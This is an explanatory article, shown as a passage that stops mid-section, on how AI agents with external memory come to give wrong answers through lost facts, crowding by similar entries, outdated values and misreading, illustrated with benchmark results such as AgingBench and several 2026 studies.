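# Why an AI agent with memory gives a wrong answer, and how to find the cause

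## How an agent with memory arrives at an answer

A stateful agent is an AI system that stores information in one session and uses it in later ones. This is now an ordinary feature, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry a name, a preference or a deadline from one chat into another weeks later. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that in November 2026 Google was giving Gemini users a page where they can see, edit and delete what the chatbot remembers about them.

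An agent with memory can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. It may have lost the right fact, retrieved someone else's, kept an old value after a newer one replaced it, or misread a correct note. Fixing one fault may not fix another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the conversation in which a user states a fact and the one in which the agent gets it wrong.

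### Why a language model needs a memory outside itself

The language model that produces an agent's words does not learn from its conversations, because a chat does not change its weights, the numbers set in training that govern its behaviour. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous because the software around the model resends the earlier turns with every new message.

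The context window limits how much the agent can send in one request. It is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to hold the reply and any hidden reasoning as well as the input. For a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the limit is 128,000 tokens. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a test built from simulated histories between a user and an assistant. For comparison, 50 sessions in that test come to about 122,000 tokens, and 200 sessions to about 444,000.

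Newer models accept more text, but the developer pays for the old turns again with every request. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, also cites evidence that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from either end. How much this still matters depends on the model. When Zhu and colleagues gave models a whole fifty-session history, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 8% of the questions about simple facts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly answered 97%. For a strong current model and a history of that length, the main reasons to use a separate memory are cost and the fact that histories keep growing.

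So developers give the agent a memory store, a lasting record outside the model that the agent writes to and reads from.

### From history to answer

What a user tells the agent goes through three stages before it shapes a later reply: writing, retrieval and use. Writing turns a session into stored memory. Retrieval takes items from that memory and places them in the context, the text that the model receives together with the question. In the use stage, the model works out which item in the context answers the question and composes a reply. The model in this stage is called the reader, and often the same model also does the writing.

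Zhu and colleagues put the writing stage in a formula, which with slightly different letters runs

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *W*(*M*ₜ, *H*ₜ; θ)

Here *M*ₜ is the store at session *t*, *H*ₜ is the dialogue of that session, and θ is everything that governs writing to the store: the model, its prompts and, in some systems, a word budget. For a question *q*, retrieval produces a context *R*(*M*ₜ, *q*), and the reader answers from that context.

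The old store *M*ₜ appears on the right-hand side because each new version of the store is built from the previous one. If the agent garbled a note in March, that note is still part of what it works from in April. Du remarks that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent records a preference correctly and a later, mistaken update overwrites it. The mistake shows only when someone asks about the preference, so the wrong answer may come many sessions after the update that caused it.

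### Three designs

The simplest design keeps the original conversation and makes it searchable. The system cuts the history into passages, typically one user message with its reply, and computes an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. It also computes an embedding for the question, and the search returns the passages nearest to it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In AgingBench's plain version, the reader writes its own search query and may search up to five times before it answers. The store holds every word, so nothing is lost at the writing stage, but the answer depends on which passages the search returns.

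Other agents keep a summary or notebook short enough to go into the prompt whole, so they don't need to search. AgingBench includes a system that, after each session, combines its old summary and the new conversation into a new summary, limited to 2% of the history's word count. In its notebook system, the model receives its numbered notes and the day's conversation and returns a list of notes to add, change or delete. The model is instructed to record what belongs to other people only as theirs. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code works similarly, loading a file of the user's instructions and a set of its own notes at the start of every conversation.

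In a design between these, a model extracts facts from the conversation and the system later searches them. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a widely used example, the open-source program Mem0. After a session, a model lists the facts it finds. For each one, the system looks up the five most similar stored facts, and the model decides whether to add, update, delete or change nothing. When a question arrives, an embedding search fetches the top five facts and the reader answers from those. This store is far tidier than a collection of transcripts, but the reader now depends on a model's earlier choices about what to store as well as on a search.

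AgingBench covers ten memory systems, which fall into these groups:

| Design | What the store holds | What reaches the reader | Systems in AgingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable passages | The original exchanges | The best matches to a search | Naive RAG, HippoRAG 2 |
| Text in the prompt | A summary or a notebook | All of it | Self-managed (the notebook), Summarize, Consolidating |
| Extracted memories | Items that a model made from the dialogue | The best matches to a search | A-Mem, MemoryOS, LightMem, SimpleMem, Mem0 |

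Commercial products combine these designs and change them over time. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can search a user's past chats with RAG and saves notes by topic; an earlier version instead wrote a summary of all the chats every 24 hours. The topic notes are short files that Claude updates during the conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a deadline moves to September, and the next chat already has the new date. Anthropic also offers developers a tool that lets the model keep a directory of files and open them only when it needs them. ChatGPT's memory started in 2024 as a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that this system "forgot everything that wasn't written down" and that the notes went stale, and describes its replacement, a background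 process that builds a memory from many past chats.

### One wrong number, five explanations

Here is an invented case, with numbers from one of AgingBench's sample histories. A user wants to reserve a study room at the library and mentions in passing that their membership number is 46912. Some weeks later, the user mentions an uncle's membership number, 98723. When the user then asks, "What's my library number?", the agent answers 98723.

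Any of the following could have happened.

- Information loss: while condensing its notes the agent dropped 46912, and the uncle's number is the only library number left in the store.
- Crowding: both numbers are in the store, but the search returns the uncle's and a few other relatives' and leaves out the user's.
- A missed update: for a month the user borrowed books on the uncle's card and told the agent so, then went back to their own card, and the agent still treats 98723 as current.
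- An operational change: the developer replaced the model that looks after the notes, and the new model threw out the user's number the first time it tidied up.
- A misreading: both numbers reach the reader, each with its owner's name beside it, and the reader copies the wrong one.

The missed update needs some extra background, because a stale answer is one that used to be right. Otherwise, the user can't tell the five failures apart. The developer has to, because they need different fixes. A more capable reader might well correct the misreading, but it can't recover a number that is no longer in the store.

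### What kind of damage, and where

People who ask what went wrong with an answer often treat two questions as one: what kind of process caused the error (the mechanism), and at what point between history and reply it occurred (the stage).

Loss, crowding, missed updates and operational changes are mechanisms, which AgingBench calls compression, interference, revision and maintenance aging. Writing, retrieval and use are stages. Misreading is the only item in the list above that names a stage instead of a mechanism, so it doesn't explain why the reader made the mistake. Crowding by similar numbers may well have been the cause.

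The same mechanism can cause a fault at different stages. Zhu and colleagues match each mechanism to one part of the system as a first approximation, suggesting that loss mainly affects writing, crowding affects retrieval, missed updates affect use, and operational changes affect the store itself. But in the example of the borrowed library card, a missed update could arise at any of three stages. The agent may never have recorded that the user had gone back to their own card. It may have recorded the change, but the search returned only the older entry. Or both entries may have reached the reader with their dates, and the reader used the older one. In the AgingBench results, systems that keep every version of a value often fail to get the current version to the reader, which is a fault at retrieval, although the matching above would place it at use.

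A failure at a single stage can also have several possible mechanisms. If 46912 is missing from the store, a summary may have reached its length limit and left it out, or it may have been lost when a new model began maintaining the notes. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fact removed by an operational change looks just like a write error, so they measure the effect of such changes by comparison with a paired control, a second run that is identical except for the change.

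In one of their case studies, six of seven memory systems gave the same wrong answer, but for different reasons. The user has a budgeting app, PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Someone named Alex has a different app, CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. After fifty sessions, the systems were asked which banking service the user's app integrates with, and six answered StarlingBank. The researchers then reran the question with perfect substitutes for parts of the pipeline. Three of the six answered correctly with better retrieval from the agent's own store. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation, so the fault was in what they had written to memory.

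The RAG system's search found both banks but missed the passages that show whose app CoinWatch is. The StarlingBank passage begins with "It", so it seemed to be about the user's app. Mem0 had kept PennyTrack, and it had kept the name ZephyrBank in a note that the user had asked where that bank is based, but no note connected the two. This failure looks partly like crowding, because a search of the store for "ZephyrBank" would find the name, and partly like loss, because the fact needed to answer the question was gone. Zhu and colleagues classify the case under writing, which is more useful to someone who has to repair Mem0.

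### How AgingBench is built

AgingBench can separate some of these processes because its designers know exactly what every history contains. They adapted ordinary conversations from LongMemEval, an older memory test, and rewrote them so that the user reveals nothing a later question might ask about. They then insert their own exchanges. Some state a fact about the user, some replace an earlier value with a new one, and others add a competitor, which is a value that resembles the right one, such as another person's number for the same attribute. The memory system receives the sessions in order, with no hint of which exchanges were added.

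The library numbers come from a history in which the user gives 46912 in session 1. The uncle's number appears in session 14 and a cousin's in session 61. By session 196, the history contains twelve such competing numbers, along with remarks on the same topic that contain no number, such as a question about the library's book fair.

A dependency graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. Its links record which value replaced which, which facts an answer depends on and which exchanges compete with it. A program uses the graph to work out the gold answer, the one marked correct in the key, at any point in the history. The gold answer for the library number is 46912 throughout. For the user's current coworking space, it is ZenCubicle after eight sessions, WhimsyHaven after a hundred and OrbitHaven after two hundred.

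At fixed checkpoints, the researchers freeze the store and ask the agent a fixed set of questions. Each question asks for a single fact, the end of a chain of facts (such as the bank behind the user's app), the current value of something that changed, or a count. A rule scores the answers, with no language model as judge. It ignores capitals and punctuation and accepts an answer that equals the gold answer or contains it with at most two extra words. For a count, the number must match. The researchers also record whether a wrong answer names a competitor and whether the agent declined to answer.

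The main runs last 50 sessions, with ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. The user states all the simple facts in the first eight sessions, so any later drop in accuracy on them reflects what happened after those sessions. The runs cover six settings, including research, project decisions and software planning, with three histories, or timelines, in each. Each pairing of a memory system with a model, called a cell, therefore has 18 timelines, except that cells with Claude Haiku 4.5 have twelve. Longer runs of 200 sessions vary one pressure at a time, such as the number of versions.

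This control makes the histories less realistic. They are synthetic, and the fifty-session version contains the competing material of two hundred sessions, with 24 successive values for each attribute that changes. Few people change their coworking space, for example, that often in fifty conversations. The error rates are useful for comparing systems and identifying kinds of failure, but much less useful for predicting how often an assistant will fail a real user.

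Most questions can also be answered with just a name or a number, and they state explicitly which fact is needed. A real user is more likely to ask the agent to book the study room and leave it to find the membership number. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues rewrote their questions as tasks like this, and they treat the question scores as a rough upper bound on reliability in real use.

The results also vary a lot between timelines. With GPT-4o mini, the plain RAG system gave a superseded value for 57% of the changing attributes, with a standard deviation of 36 points across timelines. With 18 timelines, the standard error is about 8 points, and probably somewhat more because the timelines share some background conversations. A gap of a few points between two memory systems is therefore little evidence that one is better.

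## The fact was lost when memory was written or rewritten

Information loss means the agent can no longer recover a needed fact from its memory store. The argument for looking here first is that an agent decides what to write down before it knows what anyone will ask, and no later stage can restore a fact it left out.

### Writing before the question arrives

Zhu and colleagues call this the write-before-query barrier. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem and a second one. Extraction usually happens once and isn't checked against the conversation, so a mistake can stay in memory for a long time.

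How much an agent can safely discard depends on the questions it may still face. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) groups together all histories that call for the same answers to every question that could still come. If there are *N* such groups, the memory needs at least log₂ *N* bits, because otherwise two histories with different right answers would leave the agent with the same memory. For example, if an agent has seen *m* unrelated numbers of *b* bits each, it can keep just one when the only remaining question is which was the largest, but it needs all *mb* bits when someone may ask for any of them by name. A personal assistant is much closer to the second case.

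*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) uses a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to explain why such a loss is permanent. Let *X* be the original history, *Z* what the system stores, and *A* the answer to some future question. Then

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

where *I*(*A*; *Z*) is the amount that *Z* reveals about *A*. The system makes *Z* from *X*, so *Z* can't reveal more about the answer than *X* did. The inequality doesn't imply that a given summary has lost anything, though. A note that reads "library number 46912" is as good as the whole conversation for a question about the library number. How often agents lose facts that they later need is something only experiments can settle.

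### Omission, distortion, truncation and deletion

A fact can be lost in several ways, including omission, where the writer never records it, and distortion, where the writer records it wrongly. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives an example of distortion. A user tells a coding assistant to use type hints everywhere, but the summary says only that the user prefers type hints, which loses the instruction to use them everywhere.

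*KV-LTM* (2026) cites a 2024 error analysis in which two commercial assistants lost facts at different stages. The analysis comes from LongMemEval, the older test from which AgingBench takes its conversations. Coze mostly failed to record information from some sessions, while ChatGPT recorded it early on but often altered it later when compressing the history. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's memory system.

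*TRUSTMEM* (2026) has a language model grade each memory update for omission, corruption and hallucination, which here means storing a claim the conversation doesn't support. A dropped detail counts as an omission only if a future assistant would probably answer wrongly without it.

Truncation and deletion remove facts that the writer had already recorded. In truncation, a program cuts off whatever exceeds the memory's length limit, while in deletion the model itself removes a note. An update that overwrites an older value also deletes something, but that problem belongs with facts that change. A better prompt for extracting facts won't help if a program later cuts them off.

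### How much the AgingBench systems lost

AgingBench measures loss without asking the agent anything. For each timeline it takes a sample *F* of eight facts that the user stated in the first eight sessions, and a program searches the memory for each value at the last checkpoint, *c*ₖ. The loss is

1 − (1/|*F*|) Σ in_f(*c*ₖ)

where in_f is 1 if the value of fact *f* appears in the memory and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the share of facts that are missing, averaged over timelines. Mistakes in searching or reading can't affect it.

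| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, HippoRAG 2, A-Mem, MemoryOS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| LightMem | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Self-managed notebook | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Summarize | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Consolidating | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

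Stores of raw passages lose nothing at this stage, by design. But the Consolidating system, which keeps the latest session word for word and summarizes everything older, lost 97% of the facts with GPT-6 Luna.

A more capable model reduced the loss of facts in the notebook but not in the summaries. The notebook lost three quarters of the facts with GPT-4o mini and 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5, but both summary systems lost far more with Haiku 5.5 than with the older Haiku 4.5. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found that compaction (replacing a long context with a summary) destroyed 60% of stored facts, and concluded from tests on four models that the architecture causes such loss, not the model. The AgingBench figures fit that conclusion only for the systems with a tight word limit, and even there the size of the loss varies considerably between models.

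The high figures are partly due to the test's design. The 2% word limit is tight, and the model is also prompted to preserve the many names and numbers of other people. The loss would probably be lower with a looser limit or a more typical user.

Some facts disappear almost at once and others much later. With GPT-6 Luna, the Consolidating system answered only 49% of the simple factual questions correctly at session 8, when its summary had room for only a few hundred words. With Haiku 5.5, it answered 91% correctly at session 8 but only 8% at session 50. The user had changed none of those facts, so most of the drop between those sessions came from the system rewriting its own summary. Extraction systems such as Mem0 instead lose facts mostly when they first write to memory.

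### One brand name in two memories

Zhu and colleagues followed one fact through all ten checkpoints. In session 4, a user planning a skincare shopping list mentioned being loyal to a brand called VelvetEssence, and never brought it up again. In later sessions, the user said that their neighbour Sarah liked MoonAura, their college roommate Nathan liked LushLuxe, and their colleague Emma used SparkSilhouette. At each checkpoint, the researchers asked which cosmetics brand the user was fond of.

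One of the two memories is the Summarize system with GPT-6 Luna, and the other is the notebook with GPT-4o mini.

| Checkpoints (session) | Summary | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Brand present, right answer | Brand present, right answer |
| 12, 16 and 20 | Brand present, right answer | Brand present, but the model answers MoonAura |
| 25 and 30 | Brand present, right answer | Brand gone, and the model has no answer |
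| 35 | Brand gone, and the model has no answer | Brand gone, and the model answers SparkSilhouette |
| 40 and 50 | Brand gone, and the model has no answer | Brand gone, and the model answers LushLuxe |
| 45 | Brand gone, and the model answers PrismAura | Brand gone, and the model answers LushLuxe |

Truncation removed the fact from the summary. At session 8, the line about VelvetEssence began at word 136 of 340. By session 30, it began at word 1,164 of 1,255, still correct and still linked to the user. AgingBench gives the model one more attempt when a summary runs more than 10% over its limit. If the second version is also too long, a program cuts off the end. All the rewrites in sessions 31 to 35 were too long, and the program removed between 159 and 630 words each time. The prompt included an instruction to preserve everything about the user's preferred brands, but the program cut the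 end of the summary regardless of what it contained.

The error entered the notebook much earlier, in the note from the first sessions, which describes VelvetEssence as the user's preferred *store* for skincare products. The model still answered correctly at session 8. By session 12, the notebook also had a note that Sarah was hooked on MoonAura cosmetics. That was the only note containing the word "cosmetics", and the model answered MoonAura.

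Then, after session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which mentioned VelvetEssence. The notebook had grown to 126 notes by session 50, but the later sessions mentioned only other people's brands. One new note said that Nathan had convinced the user to try LushLuxe, and LushLuxe became the answer from session 40 on.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a similar collapse. A model kept notes on how to do a set of computer tasks and rewrote all of them at every step. At one step the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. The paper attributes the collapse to rewriting everything at once. Editing note by note doesn't seem to be a complete safeguard, since the model in the AgingBench notebook example still removed nearly all of its notes.

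### Evidence from other experiments

If writing memories loses facts, a system that processes more text at once should lose more of them. *Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 questions from LongMemEval, each with its own history, by joining neighbouring sessions into sessions two, four and eight times as long. The average session grew from about 2,300 tokens to about 20,000, while the dialogue and the questions stayed the same. The test used Mem0 and MemU, two similar systems that write memories session by session.

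Both stored less as the sessions grew. In one history, Mem0 produced 162 memories from the original sessions, then 97, 59 and 28 from three successively longer versions. The question for that history was how many days the user had spent camping. The correct answer was eight, from a three-day trip to Big Sur and a five-day trip to Yellowstone. Mem0 kept both trips in the first two versions, but only Big Sur in the last two.

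The losses were also erratic. In another history, the user had bought a smoker. Mem0 recorded this when the sessions had their original length, missed it when they were twice as long, recorded it at four times the length and missed it again at eight. So whether a fact survives depends on what else is in the same session, as well as on how important the fact is. Cai and colleagues were arguing for their own system, which stores the original dialogue, and they inspected the memories by hand. But the comparison is clean, because the total information never changed.

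An changed the form of the stored text and kept the search, answering model and judge the same. In one version of the system, GPT-4o mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and extracted decisions, facts and events. The other version stored the conversation itself in 512-character pieces. On LongMemEval, 67.4% of answers were correct with the original text and 45.4% with the extracted items. On LoCoMo, a test made of long conversations between two people, the figures were 43.9% and 28.0%. The extraction system was An's own, so the comparison didn't rely on a weak version of a rival's design.

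The extracted items may have been harder to find, rather than poorer in content. An tried to separate the two explanations by storing individual sentences word for word. In that control run, the total gap was 16.3 points. An attributes 6.6 of those points to the size of the pieces and most of the rest to lost detail. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) counted how many of the words in the reference answers appeared in the stored text, and found that extracted facts lost 14.5% more than the original dialogue.

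Extraction did much better in one test, where An planted facts that fitted the extractor's categories and asked questions that combined several of them. The extracted items passed 81% of the time and the raw pieces about 25%. On LoCoMo, storing both forms was about as accurate as storing only the raw text, so the damage comes from throwing the original away.

The effect of repeated summarising is harder to assess. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) imitated a coding assistant that compresses its context whenever it runs out of room. In each of three rounds, the researchers summarised ten long programming conversations to a sixth of their length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and asked about the original conversation. Accuracy was 90.1% with the full original conversation, 43.2% after the first round and 36.8% after the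 third. It fell most for facts specific to the project, from 89.3% to 31.5%.

Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first round, which doesn't fit gradual loss. But each round also gave the model a lot of new text to read, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, was small. It may well have overlooked some answers that were still in the summary. We can't distinguish those cases from real loss using the accuracy figures.

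### Putting the missing value back

That uncertainty applies whenever a wrong answer is blamed on a missing fact, because the agent might have failed even if it had the fact. To find out, one has to restore the fact, change nothing else, and run the agent again.

Mehrotra and colleagues did so with a deliberately simple task. A model works through 64 steps, which alternate between storing a four-digit number and recalling one stored earlier. It sees only the four most recent results, but a recall step can require a number from up to eight steps back, so the model can't see some of the numbers it needs. Whenever the needed number was out of view, the researchers added to the prompt either that number, an irrelevant number of the same length, or nothing. They ran each of four models three times under each condition.

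All four models answered every affected step correctly when the missing number was restored. They answered none correctly when the irrelevant number was added, and averaged 11.3% when nothing was added. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses, but a blind guess at a four-digit number would almost never be right. The visible results include answers to earlier recall steps, so the correct number was probably sometimes still visible under another step's label.

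The irrelevant number is needed as a control because adding any number makes the prompt longer, and the model may take the number as a cue for what to answer. Comparing the right number with nothing would mix those effects with the effect of the fact itself. In a second task, the model had to find the largest of several values, and its accuracy was 64.2% with nothing added, 71.4% with irrelevant values and 100% with the right ones. Without the control, the restored information would have seemed to account for the whole gain of about 36 points, when it can account for only about 29.

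A third task shows that a store with enough room can still discard results the model needs. The store could hold 16 results, and no step needed one from further back than that. The model scored 93.4% when the store kept the latest 16, but 41.0% when it discarded whichever result the model had gone longest without using. Restoring the discarded results brought the score back to 93.4%, while supplying irrelevant values instead raised it only to 44.4%.

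In all these tests, a fixed rule removed the numbers, with no language model deciding what to write down. The experiments therefore show that a missing value is enough to cause a wrong answer, but not how often a real memory system loses one.

### Searching the store for the fact

To test for loss, the developer checks whether the fact is anywhere in the store. In the library card example, this means searching the agent's memory for 46912. The search has to include any archive of original conversations, because a fact missing from the notes may still be there.

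Older copies of the store can narrow down the cause further. If none of them contains the number, the writer omitted or garbled it. If the number was there in March and gone in April, the developer can look for a cut or deletion in the updates from those weeks.

This test can mislead because a value can survive as text after losing its link to its owner, as the name ZephyrBank did in Mem0's memory. The notebook had a milder form of this problem. From session 12 to session 20, a search would have found VelvetEssence, recorded as a store, while the agent kept answering MoonAura.

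AgingBench's loss measure is a text search of this kind, so it counts such facts as kept. If the notebook's run had ended at session 20, the wrong answer would have counted toward the crowding score, even though a badly written note helped cause it. The loss figures for systems that rewrite what users tell them are therefore probably too low. A stricter test is whether a careful reader could answer the question using only what is in the store.

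## The fact is stored, but similar entries crowd it out

Crowding means that the fact is in the memory store, but similar entries keep it from reaching the model that answers, or mislead that model. The best evidence comes from the plain RAG system in AgingBench, which can't lose a fact because it stores the original conversations. Its accuracy on the simple facts still fell between session 8 and session 50, from 99% to 62% with GPT-6 Luna answering and from 95% to 58% with GPT-4o mini.

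Zhu and colleagues call this decline "interference by construction." Between those two checkpoints, the facts themselves stayed the same while the store took in more conversation, including other people's values for the same attributes.

### How a stored passage falls below the cutoff

An embedding search returns only a fixed number of passages, *k*. If *s*(*p*, *q*) is the score that passage *p* gets for its closeness to question *q*, the right passage *p*\* has

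rank(*p*\*) = 1 + the number of passages *p* with *s*(*p*, *q*) > *s*(*p*\*, *q*)

and the search returns it only if this rank is *k* or less. A new entry doesn't change the score of an old one, but each new entry with a higher score pushes the old one down a place.

Suppose the question is "What's my library number?" and the search returns three passages. The first four entries in the table below come from the AgingBench history described earlier, but the fifth entry and all the scores are invented.

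| Session | New entry | Its score | Rank of the user's own number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's number, in a request to reserve a study room | 0.74 | 1 |
| 14 | The uncle's number | 0.81 | 2 |
| 32 | A question about the library's book fair | 0.58 | 2 |
| 61 | A cousin's number | 0.79 | 3 |
| 90 | A neighbour's number | 0.77 | 4 |

From session 90 on, the search returns three other people's numbers, and 46912 never reaches the reader. Returning more passages would only postpone this. The plain RAG system in AgingBench returns ten passages per search, but each simple fact eventually competes with 18 other entries for those ten places: twelve conflicting values and six remarks on the same topic. Searching again helps only if the reader writes a query that returns different passages.

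The way the entries are written may explain why an uncle's number would score higher than the user's own. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, compared pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. The embedding models they tested gave higher scores to short documents, exact word matches, repeated names and facts near the beginning. When a document without the answer had several of these advantages at once, the models gave the document with the answer the higher score less than 10% of the time. In the AgingBench history, the user's number comes at the end of a long sentence about a study group, while the uncle's has a short sentence to itself.

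*The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) argues that any memory searched purely by similarity of meaning must eventually lose items this way. Each new entry has some small chance μ of landing close enough to a stored item to displace it. If Λ(*t*) entries are expected by time *t*, the chance that none has displaced the item is

*R*(*t*) = exp(−μΛ(*t*))

which goes to zero as entries accumulate. This formula treats the item as lost once a single competitor gets ahead of it. With ten results, the item survives until ten competitors do. Under the same assumptions, if five closer competitors are expected, the item keeps first place with a probability of 0.7% but stays in the top ten with a probability of 97%. If twenty are expected, it stays in the top ten only 0.5% of the time.

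The theorem assumes that competing entries keep arriving forever. That may not happen for a given fact, since few people ever mention more than two or three library numbers. The risk is greater for an agent that serves a whole company and stores a budget for every client.

The same paper found that keyword search avoided the problem in its tests. It concluded that keyword search does this by ignoring meaning, because it agreed with an embedding search on only 15.5% of queries. Agreement with embedding search isn't a very good measure of usefulness, since embedding search is the one that loses items. But keyword search might not help with the library number, because the relatives' entries contain the same words.

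### Never found, dropped later, or shown beside a competitor

Many systems search in two steps. A quick search collects candidate passages, and a second model scores each one more carefully and keeps the best few. The quick search may miss the right passage, or the second model may score it too low to keep.

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, counted both kinds of failure on 108 questions from REALTALK, a set of ten conversations in which real people exchanged messages over 21 days. Answering each question requires several messages together, which they call its proof set. In their example, someone asks whether a person behaves irresponsibly, and the answer requires both an episode about health precautions and another about work obligations.

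Their own system, EviCover, works out what evidence a question requires and searches for each part separately. It then passes ten messages to the reader. The proof sets fared as follows:

| What happened to the proof set | Questions |
|---|---|
| The search never found all of it | 45 |
| Part of it was lost when the second model scored the candidates | 3 |
| All of it was among the candidates, but part was missing from the final ten messages | 22 |
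| All of it reached the reader | 38 |

A simpler system searched by keyword and embedding and kept the ten highest-scoring messages. Its top 60 candidates included 50 complete proof sets, and its final ten included 36.

The final cut to ten messages discarded evidence that would have fit. A perfect choice from EviCover's candidates would have kept all 60 proof sets that were still complete at that point. The scoring model rates each message separately, so it can select several messages about one episode and leave out the only message about the other. The messages that crowd out the evidence in such a case are relevant, unlike the uncle's library number.

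The 45 proof sets that the search never completed are weaker evidence of crowding. Of the supporting messages that contain text, 63% share no significant word with the question, so many of them may have ranked low simply because they matched it poorly, regardless of what else was in the store. A text search can't find another 33 of the 327 supporting messages because they contain only media and have no text in the dataset.

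A judge model rated 89.5% of answers correct or partly correct when the reader received the complete proof set, and 71.4% when it didn't. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko point out that easier questions may also have evidence that is easier to find, so the missing messages don't necessarily explain the whole gap.

The model that writes the answer can also receive the right evidence alongside a similar but wrong entry. In the PennyTrack case, LightMem, like the RAG system, retrieved the right bank but still answered with the wrong one.

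A strong model seldom makes this mistake if the context also shows what each value belongs to. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the original passages that stated the right value and its competitors, it got only 2% of questions wrong at session 50. Smaller models do worse with many competitors. In *The Price of Meaning*, Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect with fewer than 100 competitors in its context and almost always wrong with more than 200.

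A few similar memories may make answers somewhat worse even when the model is given all the memories it needs. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested how models respond when a user's memories conflict. In 60 cases, the conflicting memories stayed in view while the number of other memories on the same subject rose from zero to six. The average score fell from 13.26 to 12.63 with one judge model and from 13.35 to 12.48 with another, a drop of about 5 to 7%. The models detected the conflicts nearly as well but handled them less well.

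### Changing only the number of competitors

To measure the effect of crowding alone, a researcher has to keep the raw history so that nothing is lost, leave every fact unchanged so that nothing goes out of date, and vary only the number of similar entries. Ideally, the researcher also replaces any entries removed with unrelated text of the same length, so that the store stays the same size.

AgingBench does the first two for its simple facts, but in its main runs the competitors accumulate as the history grows. A later checkpoint therefore has more text of every kind. The generator has a setting for the number of rival values, but the published runs that vary one pressure at a time change other things, such as how many versions an attribute goes through. (Old versions of a value can crowd out the current one too, but then the fact has changed.)

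Some control questions in those longer runs help rule out length as the cause. They ask about attributes that the user states once, such as a nutritionist's name, and for which the published settings list no rival values. After 200 sessions, the plain RAG system still answered 96% to 100% of these questions correctly. A long history seems to do little harm when nothing in it resembles the fact.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) varied the number of competing entries in a simulation. They stored 1,000 facts with dates spread over 30 simulated days and searched them by similarity, with a penalty for age. They fitted a curve in which accuracy is proportional to *t*⁻ᵇ, where *t* is the fact's age. With no competitors, *b* was 0.009, so a search would find 30-day-old facts about 97% as often as one-day-old facts. With 10,000 competitors and the same age penalty,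 *b* was 0.460, so it would find them only about 21% as often.

The REALTALK results also suggest that a message's age alone matters little. The simpler system passed on 32% of the supporting messages from the last two days of a conversation and 35% of those at least two weeks old.

The size of the effect in the simulation depends heavily on the embeddings. The curves come from embeddings cut down to 64 numbers, and with 128 numbers *b* never rose above 0.020. Barman and colleagues reply that ordinary embedding models use their several hundred numbers so unevenly that they behave as if they had about 16. MiniLM, one such model, failed completely at full size once each fact had 20 close competitors. But three AgingBench systems (A-Mem, MemoryOS and LightMem) search with a MiniLM model, and crowding lowered their accuracy by 22 to 48 points, a serious loss but well short of total failure. These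 systems can give the reader several results, while the simulation counted only the top one.

*The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports this effect with far fewer competing entries. The researchers stored one, two, four or eight facts about each person and searched with the person's name. An embedding search from 2020 ranked the intended fact first in 94.1% of cases with one fact per person, 76.3% with two, 58.2% with four and 44.7% with eight. Part of this decline comes from the vague query, because a name alone doesn't indicate which of several facts is wanted.

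*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much the query matters. Each of 300 short histories contained ten facts, and each question uniquely identified one of them. When the memory kept only the latest five facts and the search returned three, 319 of 600 questions failed. In all 319, the memory had already discarded the fact, so crowding caused none of the failures. When the memory kept all ten facts, the search always found the right one.

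Huang then changed the question to "What is the value?", which doesn't specify which fact is wanted. All ten facts were still in memory, but the search by word overlap found the right one only 31.3% of the time, about as often as picking three of the ten at random would.

Ten short facts are much easier to search than months of conversation, so the absence of crowding in the first version is weak evidence of how common it is in practice. But the contrast helps explain the AgingBench result. Only the word "my" in "What's my library number?" distinguishes the user's number from the uncle's. A request to book a study room needs the number but doesn't mention it, so the search has even less information to find the right entry.

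### Accuracy on facts still in memory

AgingBench measures crowding as

Acc(*c*₁) − Acc(*c*ₖ)

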